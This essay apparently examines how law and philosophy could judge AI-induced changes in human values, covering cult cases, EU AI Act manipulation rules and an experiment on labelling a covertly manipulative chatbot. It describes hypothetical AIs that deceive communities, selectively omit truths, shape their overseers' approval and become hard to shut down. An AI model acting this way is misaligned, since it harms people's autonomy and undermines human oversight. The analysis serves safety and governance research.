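Much of the legal argument assumed that the church's methods were nearly irresistible. Barker, who studied the church from the inside, followed over a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls that 90% did not join and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5% of attendees were still members by then.

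An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found much the same. In a 21-day programme, 71% of participants dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners accepted the church's creed no more strongly than the people who dropped out late in the programme, but they had weaker ties to people outside the church.

These numbers rule out an irresistible technique, but they don't rule out fraud, which may work on only one person in ten, or manipulation that people could resist. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop under an assumed identity at Camp K, where Molko and Leal had also stayed. She didn't find the brainwashing she expected but was struck by how powerfully the group's subtle social methods affected her.

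Testimony from former members doesn't settle the matter either. Barker notes that people who had been deprogrammed condemned the movements much more than people who had left on their own, and advocates of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on testimony from the deprogrammed. Deprogramming may have changed how people remembered their conversion, or it may have helped them see it clearly. An enforcer that "rescued" members of the manipulated community and then asked what had happened to them would face the same uncertainty.

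Barker also found that a large majority of the first generation of children born into the church later left it. This offers hope that a reshaped people might recover, but these children, unlike the children of the persuaded community, could meet people who had learned something different.

### Wills, gifts and suspicious benefits

In *Hall v Hall* (1868), an English court distinguished persuasion from pressure on people making wills. A relative may appeal to affection, gratitude or pity, but a will is invalid if pressure overpowered the person's volition "without convincing the judgement". The persuaded community passes this test because its AI convinced people's judgement. The conversion of the manipulated community's doubters fails, since they gave in because the AI cut them off from their friends.

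The law also covers beliefs induced by fraud. Winifred Edwards had made a will that divided most of her estate equally between her three sons. Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of the estate of Winifred Victoria Edwards* (2007) describes how one son turned her against the other beneficiaries with false accusations, and she made a new will leaving everything to him. The court set the new will aside. English law makes an exception for an accuser who honestly believes his false claims, so this rule would not cover an AI that sincerely misinformed people.

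The main weakness is the standard of proof. Under *Edwards v Edwards and others* (2007), the facts must be inconsistent with any explanation other than undue influence. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* concluded in 2025 that this standard is too difficult to meet, because the influence usually happens in private. It recommended letting courts infer undue influence if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills* explains that the person relying on the will would then have to satisfy the court that there was none.

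English courts use a similar rule for contracts and gifts between living people. If someone makes a gift to a person they trusted, and ordinary motives don't readily explain it, the recipient has to show that the giver decided freely. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and given the sisterhood her fortune. Its rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered what remained of the money if she had not waited six years after leaving to ask for it. The judges did not have to decide whether her religion was true, or even whether she had believed in it. California applies a similar idea, and Mosk allowed Molko to seek the return of his $6,000 because the church might have taken unfair advantage of his trust.

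For the persuaded community, this is the most useful rule in the case law. Its members trusted the AI that taught them, and they came to believe that public decisions are best left to machines, a belief that greatly benefits the AI. Under a rule like the one for gifts, the AI would have to show that people had access to independent advice, and the enforcer wouldn't have to prove a secret plan. The rule would be less useful against an AI that gained nothing from the creed and thought stillness was good for people.

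### Groups that survive without their culture

The Genocide Convention of 1948 is the closest thing in international law to a survival guarantee. It protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups against five acts: killing their members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. A prosecutor must prove one of these acts and intent to destroy the group, at least in part.

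Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", wanted the law to protect more than physical survival, because he thought an oppressor could destroy a people by destroying its language, religion and institutions, even if the individuals lived on. The UN Secretariat's first draft of the Genocide Convention, in 1947, accordingly listed cultural genocide alongside physical and biological genocide, and defined it to include banning a group's language and systematically destroying its books and monuments.

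In October 1948 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted by 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention. Opponents said that the concept was too vague and belonged in agreements on human rights and minorities. Denmark's delegate thought that putting the closing of libraries in the same treaty as mass murder in gas chambers showed no sense of proportion. Self-interest probably mattered too, since several of the opposing governments were then trying to assimilate indigenous peoples.

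The transfer of children had been on the list of cultural acts, but Greece proposed keeping it, and the committee agreed by 20 to 13, with 13 abstentions. Supporters compared it to preventing births, because a group whose children grow up as members of another people has no next generation. Venezuela's delegate pointed out that such children stay alive and acquire new customs, a new religion and probably a new language, so by banning the practice the committee had accepted that a group could be destroyed without anyone dying.

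As a result, an AI might be committing genocide if it took the persuaded community's children away and had another people teach them the creed, but it would not be if it taught them the same creed in their own homes.

The Genocide Convention's reference to "mental harm" might cover the stimulated community. China's delegate had pressed for the treaty to include harm to mental health because Japan had spread narcotics in occupied China. When the United States ratified the treaty, it said it understood mental harm to mean permanent impairment of mental faculties "through drugs, torture or similar techniques". Forced implants that took away people's goals could fit that description, though a prosecutor would still have to prove an intention to destroy the group.

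Later courts have kept to the narrow reading. In its 2001 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking only a group's culture is not genocide, although destroying mosques can be evidence of intent to destroy the people who pray in them. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2007.

Critics say the omission of cultural genocide from the Genocide Convention has left some of the worst assaults on peoples without a proper legal name. At least 150,000 indigenous children passed through Canada's residential schools, which set out to replace their languages and beliefs. In 2015 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called this cultural genocide, a term that creates no liability under the Convention. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found that China had committed genocide against the Uyghurs,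 but based this finding on measures to prevent births. It also heard extensive evidence of political indoctrination in camps, but classed the abuses there as torture and other crimes against humanity. Other laws can therefore punish much of the violence that accompanies forced assimilation, but they are less help when the assimilation is gentle.

### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict how people act on a belief, for example to protect public safety, but they may never restrict the freedom to hold one, even in a national emergency. The article also forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a belief of their choice.

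The rule works best against obvious coercion. South Korea used to run an "ideology conversion system" that offered prisoners better treatment and a chance of parole if they renounced communism. Yong-Joo Kang refused and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. The UN Human Rights Committee did not need to decide whether he was right about communism to find, in 2003, that the system had violated Article 18 and other provisions.

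Ordinary persuasion is harder to judge. Greece convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he discussed religion with the wife of an Orthodox cantor in her home. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar article in a European treaty, ruled in his favour in 1993. It accepted that a state could punish "improper" proselytism, such as brainwashing or putting pressure on people in distress, but found that the Greek courts had repeated the statute's wording without showing what was improper about his methods.

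In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested that the right to freedom of thought has four parts. People don't have to reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts or alter those thoughts by impermissible means, and governments should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. To identify impermissible influence, he proposed looking at whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, how unequal the parties' power was, and whether the person was harmed.

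The persuaded community does badly on the tests of consent and power, and probably on concealment if the AI hid the purpose of its lessons, but it might do well on the test of harm. Shaheed did not say how to weigh these factors, and his report is not binding.

When a treaty protects a freedom absolutely, no public benefit can justify violating it. A court that defined violations broadly would therefore have to condemn many schools, advertisements and sermons. This gives judges a strong reason to define violations narrowly, so the treaty may end up protecting its most heavily protected freedom from only the crudest interference.

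### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the first major legal ban written specifically for manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

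The ban combines a process test with a baseline test, because an authority has to examine the technique and also work out what people would have decided without it. It also requires harm, which excludes many of the remaining cases. For example, it would probably not cover an AI that deceived someone into a healthy, happy and solvent life.

The draft EU AI Act referred only to distorted behaviour, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed adding distorted preferences. A system that learns what someone likes also changes what it shows them, which can change what they like. Their behaviour may change only much later, when it would be difficult to trace the change back to the system. Parliament's draft also left "informed decision" undefined. The paper proposed counting a decision as informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, is free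 from manipulation and understands how the AI is influencing them.

The final Act still refers to behaviour. Adding preferences would bring it closer to the persuaded community's case, but could cover too much, because the proposed definition of a preference includes any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Finley's new love of jazz would count, and an authority would have to rely on the word "manipulate" to distinguish it from harmful cases. The proposal would also do little for contented people as long as the authority had to prove significant harm, because proving it would mean judging their values.

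The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines that month, which leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and some member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them.

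### Rules that developers write for their own models

AI companies have written rules that go further than the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

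The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. The forms of steering it lists include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints. This rule covers the persuaded community more clearly than any of the laws above, because the AI there persuaded people by selecting what to tell them. But the rule is aimed at the model's own agenda, and in most of the persuasion experiments the AI was pursuing someone else's. A separate restriction on targeted political manipulation addresses part of that problem.

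Anthropic's document also relies partly on endorsement. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, and it accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it. But the persuaded community would probably endorse its reliance on machines, so in such a case any objection must rest mostly on the rule about legitimate means.

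Neither company has to prove harm before correcting a model, so these rules can cover influence that a court would ignore. They are also much easier to change. Each company writes its own rules, trains its model to follow them and decides whether the model has done so. Neither document gives people influenced by the model a way to appeal.

### What enforcers needed besides a changed mind

Most of these enforcers judged the means of influence or its tangible effects, and avoided judging the belief:

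| Enforcer or rule | What it examines | What else must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| *Katz* | Ability to meet basic needs | Grave disability |
| *Molko* | Lies about the recruiter's identity | Reliance and damage |
| Undue influence over wills | Coercion or fraud | That it produced the will |
| Genocide Convention | Five listed acts | Intention to destroy the group |
| Article 18 | Coercion | Impaired freedom to hold or adopt a belief |
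| EU AI Act | Manipulative techniques | A distorted decision and significant harm |
| Developers' rules | The model's methods | Nothing further |

The clearest exception is the trial in *Katz*, where experts treated the converts' new personalities as evidence of coercion, but the appeal court overturned the orders. Deciding what counts as harm can again require a judgment about values, as it might under the AI Act, but courts have mostly dealt with harms that people of many outlooks recognise, such as lost money or mental illness.

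That approach suits a society in which induced belief usually causes other harm too. But the persuaded community has lost no money, its members are healthy, and nobody has locked them up. Almost every case also began when someone objected, whether a parent, a former convert, a disinherited son or a stubborn prisoner. The persuaded community might never complain, so an enforcer would have to open an investigation itself, on behalf of people who would say that nothing was wrong.

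## Whether an enforcer can avoid imposing its own standard

When nobody complains, the enforcer has to decide for itself whether anything is wrong. A judge in a fraud case can start from what the plaintiff lost, but the persuaded community has no plaintiff, so the enforcer might judge by its own opinions about how people should live. Political philosophers have long had the same worry about governments, and many have argued that a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

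### Neutral reasons, neutral effects and neutral procedures

A government might try to be neutral in its reasons for making laws, in the effects of those laws, or in the procedures it follows. The philosopher John Rawls relied mainly on neutral reasons. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, explains that laws can't be neutral in their effects, because the freedoms they guarantee lead some people to abandon their religion, whatever the government intends. But a government can justify its laws by what Rawls called public reasons, which appeal to interests that all citizens share, such as safety, basic liberties and enough to live on, and don't depend on whether any religion is true.

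Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* that having neutral reasons for a policy is not enough to make it neutral. Suppose legislators have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true, but make it the official religion because people will then respect the state more. They have plainly taken a side, though they haven't judged any way of life to be better. An enforcer whose job is to keep people alive could easily do the same. People who value stillness probably start fewer wars and climb fewer mountains than people who value discovery, so the enforcer would have a neutral reason to spread the creed of stillness.

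Requiring neutral effects, however, would be too demanding. Patten points out that dull and unpopular ways of life do worse under basic liberties than they would in a society that locked people into them. Nearly every policy helps some ways of life more than others, and measuring how much requires a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as a baseline test.

Patten's own proposal is closer to a neutral procedure, in which the state should accommodate rival ways of life equally and accept that some will do better than others. In one of his examples, a council opens a field to any team sport. Nearly everyone wants to play softball, and the few cricketers can never find enough players for a game, but the council has treated both groups alike. An enforcer following this model would apply the same rules to people who preach stillness and people who preach ambition, and accept whichever creed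 won.

Joseph Raz thought that governments could not even come close to neutrality. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out his argument that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. Suppose the AI that teaches the persuaded community runs on the enforcer's electricity. Leaving the power on helps the AI spread the creed, and cutting it off helps the creed's opponents, so which course is neutral depends on what counts as normal. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski suggested going by what people could rationally expect. Iwasa replies that expectations don't always determine which course is neutral, and they wouldn't here, because the AI also taught people what to expect.

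*Liberalismo político* (Reis, 2025) describes Raz's distinction between moderate and radical neutrality. Under the moderate version, a government gives people equal chances to live by the ideals they have. Under the radical version, it must also avoid making people more likely to adopt one ideal than another. An enforcer that polices value change is concerned with which ideals people adopt, so it would need the radical version, which it could breach just by feeding and schooling children.

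Reis also discusses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that liberalism is presented as standing above rival traditions but is one more tradition with its own idea of the good. Reis concedes that absolute neutrality is impossible but still thinks governments can justify their laws neutrally. Patten can accept even more of MacIntyre's charge, because Patten bases neutrality on a value he admits isn't neutral. He thinks people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they actually hold, which he calls self-determination. A state committed to this value has a strong, though not always decisive, reason to treat different ways of life equally.

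An enforcer could copy this structure by openly declaring one value and treating people equally in light of it. Patten's value would not serve this purpose, because the members of the manipulated community sincerely hold their creed and have a fair opportunity to live by it. To object to their situation, the enforcer needs a further value about how people come to hold their ideals.

Each kind of test for authentic change relies on such a value. Someone using a process test has to decide whether a threat of damnation counts as pressure. Someone using an endorsement test has to decide whether to ask the ancestors or the living, and someone using a baseline test has to decide whether to compare an AI teacher with a human tutor or with no teacher. Better records would help an enforcer apply these choices but not make them.

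If the enforcer needs values anyway, letting it promote good ones might seem more honest. Raz held roughly this view about governments. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the doctrine that the state has a duty to promote its subjects' good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* shows that a perfectionist state need not have a single official way of life. It could stay neutral between ideals that reason can't rank and discourage only worthless ones. That may be reasonable for a government that voters can remove, but a permanent enforcer that wrongly judged stillness or ambition worthless could suppress it forever.

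### Bodies, methods or capacities

There are three main positions on how far an enforcer should go without ranking ways of life. It could protect only people's bodies, police the methods others use to influence people, or also protect a short list of capacities.

An enforcer that protects people only from physical harm has to make the fewest judgments about what they should value, and it has no pretext for punishing beliefs. If it also had authority over values, it could treat any opposition to its rule as a symptom of manipulation, and a permanent institution with that excuse would be very hard to resist.

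But staying out of a contest can decide who wins it. Reis recounts an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which a father favours the stronger of his two children by refusing to intervene in their quarrel. An enforcer that prevents violence but ignores persuasion favours whoever persuades best, which is likely to be an AI. It might even stop people from shutting that AI down, since shutting down the machines that feed them would endanger lives.

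The enforcer could deal with the worst of this by policing the methods used to change people's values. It would forbid lies, threats and forced implants, whatever values they promoted. A missionary, an atheist and a machine would all work under the same rules, much as the softball and cricket players had the same right to the field. Courts already work like this much of the time, so the enforcer would have some precedents to follow.

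The rules would still affect some creeds more than others. A religion that spreads through open debate would hardly be affected, while one that relies on obedience to elders might have to change how its members raise children. The enforcer would also have to decide whether to forbid influencing people by choosing which truths they hear. Allowing this would leave the persuaded community unprotected, but forbidding it would require every school to justify its choice of what to teach. A ban on lying would also come too late to protect people who inherited a false belief from their deceived great-grandparents.

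Protecting capacities means asking what people can do now. A short list might include access to unfiltered information, freedom to dissent without punishment, and a practical way to leave. Most people have some use for these whatever they value. Even a devout follower of stillness might want to know whether the wars in the history books happened. An inspector could also check much of the list by asking a library for the history of a successful parliament, seeing what happens to someone who publicly doubts the creed, and finding out whether the people who left last year reached their destinations.

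Some ways of life depend on limiting these capacities. A closed convent may ban newspapers, and Freeman mentions that American law exempts Amish children from compulsory schooling at fourteen, which probably makes it harder for them to leave later. An enforcer could tolerate the convent as long as the nuns were free to go, but would find it harder to excuse a community that kept children from learning enough to have that choice. Patten's answer to people who say this discriminates against them is that they contradict themselves if they claim a fair chance to live by their own ideals while denying others the same chance.

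The answer works against rulers who lock others in, but less well when everyone would freely give up the right to leave. A capacity can also exist without anyone using it. The persuaded community would pass if its library contained every book, even if nobody wanted to read the ones about successful parliaments.

| Community | Protect bodies only | Police methods | Protect capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
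| Stimulated | No action | Act if anyone forced people to have implants | Act if people can't switch the implants off and think clearly |
| Manipulated | No action | Act against the lies and threats, but little help for descendants | Act while doubters lose their friends or the true history is missing |
| Persuaded | No action | Depends on whether selecting truths is a forbidden method | Act if the omitted truths are hard to find |
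| Self-directed | No action | No action | No action if dissenters can speak and leave |

The best of these options is to protect people's capacities and ban obvious abuses such as forced implants. This isn't neutral, because it assumes that people should be able to learn, object and leave. But it allows very different ways of life, including a life of stillness, and if the assumption is wrong in some case, the enforcer will have given people options they didn't want rather than replaced their values.

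### When stopping a change does the harm

Nora Ammann, who invented the three jazz lovers, argues that preventing a legitimate change of values is also a harm. A society that kept Daniel away from concerts would subject him to arbitrary power and deny him a say in his own life. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that, because people have so often been wrong about what is valuable, they should protect their ability to revise their best current view even while they act on it.

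This harm can occur without anybody forbidding anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for the replacement of a value by a simple measure of it. When a school grades its pupils, pupils and teachers pay attention to what the grades measure and gradually stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, so they don't correct the grades for leaving those qualities out.

Ammann expects advanced AI to make this worse. A human recruiter who reads an unusual application may realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria will be better at finding candidates who fit them and at ignoring everyone else, so the firm has less chance to learn.

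Suppose an enforcer measured a whole civilisation's attachment to self-government and discovery every year and intervened whenever the score fell. It might preserve both values for a thousand years while making it nearly impossible for anyone to discover a new one. An influence budget would have the same fault if the enforcer kept to it too strictly. The self-directed community would suffer most, since an overcautious enforcer might interrupt its generations of reading and argument as soon as they led to unfamiliar ideas.

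Ammann still regards the exploitation of people's changeable values as the more pressing danger. That seems right for the next few decades, when many companies and governments will have reasons to influence people. It could easily be the less pressing danger under a guarantee that has lasted for centuries, with one institution watching everybody else.

### What a flagged change is worth

How often an enforcer would interfere with authentic change depends on both the accuracy of its test and how rare induced change is. Suppose that 1,000 people undergo large changes in their values, and that 50 of the changes (5%) are induced. If the test catches 90% of the induced changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 45 induced changes and 95 authentic ones, so only 32% of the 140 flagged changes are induced.

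In general,

**share of flags that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)**

where b is the share of changes that are induced, s is the share of induced changes that the test catches, and f is the share of authentic changes that it wrongly flags. If half of all changes were induced, the same test would be right about 90% of its flags. With b at 5%, f would have to fall below about 4.7% before most flags were correct. A clean result is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged changes are induced.

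Nobody knows the true value of b, and it depends on the definition of induced change, so an enforcer's standard affects its estimate of b as well as its verdicts. An enforcer that counts all advertising as manipulation will think b is high, and will therefore trust the same flags much more than one that doesn't.

The enforcer's response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. Reversing every flagged change would undo about two authentic changes for each induced one. If the enforcer instead sent everyone it flagged a list of books with the best opposing arguments, the 95 people with authentic changes would lose at most a few evenings to reading.

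### Labelling manipulation during the conversation

One experiment suggests that warning people early could prevent much of the influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 American adults seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For example, when someone asked about managing their money, the AI nudged them towards high-risk decisions. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then chose one of the topics where their belief and confidence were lowest, sent the AI seven to ten messages, and rated the statement again.

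The AI behaved the same way for everyone, but 238 participants also saw labels. After the AI's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation, which looked like a nutrition label.

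People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim, while people with labels moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The topics had low initial ratings, so regression to the mean may account for some of the movement in both groups, but not for the 12-point difference between them, since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

The labels greatly lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics and intentions but had less effect on their willingness to act on its advice. People could also benefit from the labels without resisting the AI. Even with labels, they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%.

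All this depended on knowing the AI's plan. The researchers had it choose a tactic and an aim before it wrote each reply, and they took the labels from those choices. When they tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, the results were poor. Two of the researchers independently judged 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Stronger classifiers may do much better, but if careful human readers disagree about which replies are manipulative, it is unclear what a classifier should learn to match.

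An enforcer should therefore demand access to the plans of any AI that teaches or advises large numbers of people, rather than try to infer manipulation from transcripts. In the persuaded community, a plan to move the exhausted explorers to an earlier lesson would be far stronger evidence of manipulation than the lesson itself. This works only if the AI acts on the plan the enforcer sees.

The experiment also covered only one session with an AI instructed to manipulate. Smith and colleagues warn that labels could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they should leave, and suggest that an AI should drop its hidden aim when a user objects.

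### The enforcer's own influence

Labels that can reduce persuasion by three-quarters would also give whoever writes them a lot of power. Every participant in the experiment talked to a manipulative AI, so the results don't show what happens when a label is false. If people trust false labels as much as true ones, an enforcer could protect the creed of stillness by labelling every argument for ambition as emotional pressure.

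An enforcer would influence people even if it never lied. It would decide which investigations to announce and which communities to describe as manipulated, and it might also run the schools. Some people would want it to go further. MacAskill hopes that advanced AI systems will have good moral character and will push back on the people they advise, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". A good friend who does this is one voice among many, but if the same AI advised everybody for centuries, its guidance could determine what a civilisation valued.

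Human overseers are the usual safeguard, but the enforcer can influence their values too. Suppose 60% of the first overseers approve of how the enforcer runs the schools, and a century later 95% do. The schools may have improved, or they may have taught the later overseers to approve of them, and the vote would be the same in either case. An enforcer that sincerely believed in its methods would take the rising approval as confirmation, so it could impose its own standard without any dishonesty.

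Dividing the job would help. MacAskill argues that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might gradually become something like a world government. He therefore prefers a coalition of countries, or a single country with power widely distributed inside it. He also suggests that countries outside the lead could build up their own chip production to keep some bargaining power. For a survival guarantee, this could mean three enforcers that different parties built and control. If their errors are independent and each has the error rates used above, the results for 1,000 changes would be:

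| Who must agree before acting | Induced changes caught, out of 50 | Authentic changes wrongly flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer alone | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Any two of three | 49 | 27 | 65% |
| All three | 36 | 1 | 97% |

Requiring two out of three reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three almost eliminates false flags but misses more than a quarter of the induced changes, so it might suit a drastic remedy better than a mild one.

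Independence is a strong assumption, though. If three companies trained their systems on the same books, or if they all rely on the teaching AI's records, the systems will tend to make the same mistakes, and three enforcers are no better than one if they always agree. The enforcers could also compete for public support by reshaping people's values in their own favour, and if they deadlocked, whoever was already influencing the population could continue.

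A different advantage of reviewers from outside the enforcer's reach is that the enforcer hasn't had the chance to shape them. They could come from a community that gets its news and schooling elsewhere. After a few centuries there may be no such community, but an archived AI system from the founding period could serve instead, provided that nobody had altered it. Its values would be out of date, so it should judge only whether the enforcer had broken the agreed rules, not whether the results were good. For example, a reviewer archived in 1750 could still report whether someone had forged the history books, even if we would reject its views on women's education.

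This requires founders to write down the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. An enforcer that can choose its baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its own conduct look acceptable. Even with written rules, a later enforcer could keep the word "manipulation" and change what it means. Founders could make this harder by recording their verdicts on several hundred imaginary cases, with reasons, and requiring each new version of the enforcer to judge the same cases. If the verdicts changed, the enforcer would have to explain why publicly, although the change would not prove that it had become worse.

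### Undoing a change that people are glad of

Suppose the enforcer correctly concludes that an AI manipulated a community whose members are content and want to stay as they are. If the enforcer changes their values back against their will, it induces a value change itself, as the deprogrammers did before the Katz decision set limits on them. Most of the members were also born into the creed, so they have no earlier values to restore.

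The mildest remedy is for the enforcer to stop whatever caused the value change, by ordering the AI to stop lying or forbidding anyone to fit implants in babies. This leaves adults' values alone and may be enough for the stimulated community, since nobody inherits an implant. It would do less for the manipulated community, where parents would keep teaching the creed. In the persuaded community, someone would still have to choose the lessons after the AI stopped.

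Restoring information goes further towards imposing a standard. The enforcer could publish the evidence that the wars never happened and put the missing material on parliaments back into the curriculum, but it would then be choosing which truths people hear, as the AI did. One solution is to have several groups with different views, including defenders of the creed, write their own accounts, and to let people read them in any order.

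Some people would still consider it disrespectful to challenge a creed that a community has built its life around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ideas of respect that lead to different answers. On the first, respecting people means respecting their ability to examine and revise their views, so giving them good reasons to reconsider shows respect. On the second, it means respecting the doctrines themselves, if people came to them reasonably and the doctrines are central to who they are.

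The creed is central to the manipulated community's identity, but an enforcer can't decide whether people came to it reasonably without first judging how they acquired it. An enforcer can avoid this circularity by respecting people's ability to reason. This approach also suits an enforcer whose flags are often wrong, because a self-directed person flagged by mistake can reject the new arguments they receive.

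An enforcer could also offer to reverse a change rather than impose the reversal. Someone in the stimulated community might switch off their implant for three months, with a guarantee that they could turn it back on afterwards. A member of the persuaded community might spend a year in a town that governs itself. Both could take independent advice first and refuse without penalty. The option to return matters as much as the option to leave, because without it anyone who accepted out of curiosity would be trapped.

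It might be that few people would accept the offer. Those who do are likely to be the most restless, so their experiences won't show what everyone else would think. The offer should still stay open permanently, because people who refuse it may have grandchildren who want it. Leaving it open is also better than repeating it, because asking people every week whether they were sure about their values would soon wear them down.

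If everyone declines the offer, the enforcer has to accept that. It could have good evidence that an AI manipulated a community's founders and still have no acceptable way to change their descendants' minds. Early detection is therefore much more valuable than a good remedy, because people in the first generation still have earlier values of their own, and many would probably welcome help recovering them.

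### Commitments that expire

Any standard for judging value change may be wrong, which is a reason not to make it permanent. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. He recommends this particularly where nobody yet has the wisdom to make a lasting decision. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued, in a letter to James Madison, that every constitution should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill notes that Jefferson's argument wouldn't apply to a generation that lived forever, though he thinks we should then treat people's distant future selves as different people.

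Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those took effect four years after that. According to MacAskill, making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Religious and secular founders who could never agree on a permanent definition of manipulation might accept one for 20 years.

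MacAskill also mentions measuring the period by the amount of computation performed instead of by the calendar. This would suit rules about influence, because an AI that holds a billion conversations a day could change a population in far less than 20 years.

Letting the whole guarantee expire would be reckless, since a single bad vote could then remove people's protection against being killed. The ban on killing can be permanent while the rules about influence come up for renewal. But a renewal vote gives everyone who wants different rules a date to prepare for. MacAskill warns that people might spend huge resources competing for influence when an agreement comes up for renewal. If they can reshape voters' values, doing so may take fewer resources than any other way of winning.

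The founders also have to decide what happens if nobody votes. The members of the stimulated community have no goals and probably wouldn't vote, so any protection that lapsed without a vote would disappear just when they needed it. It would be safer to let the detailed rules lapse but preserve access to information, dissent and exit unless people voted to end them. The persuaded community could still vote, freely and almost unanimously, to close the library.
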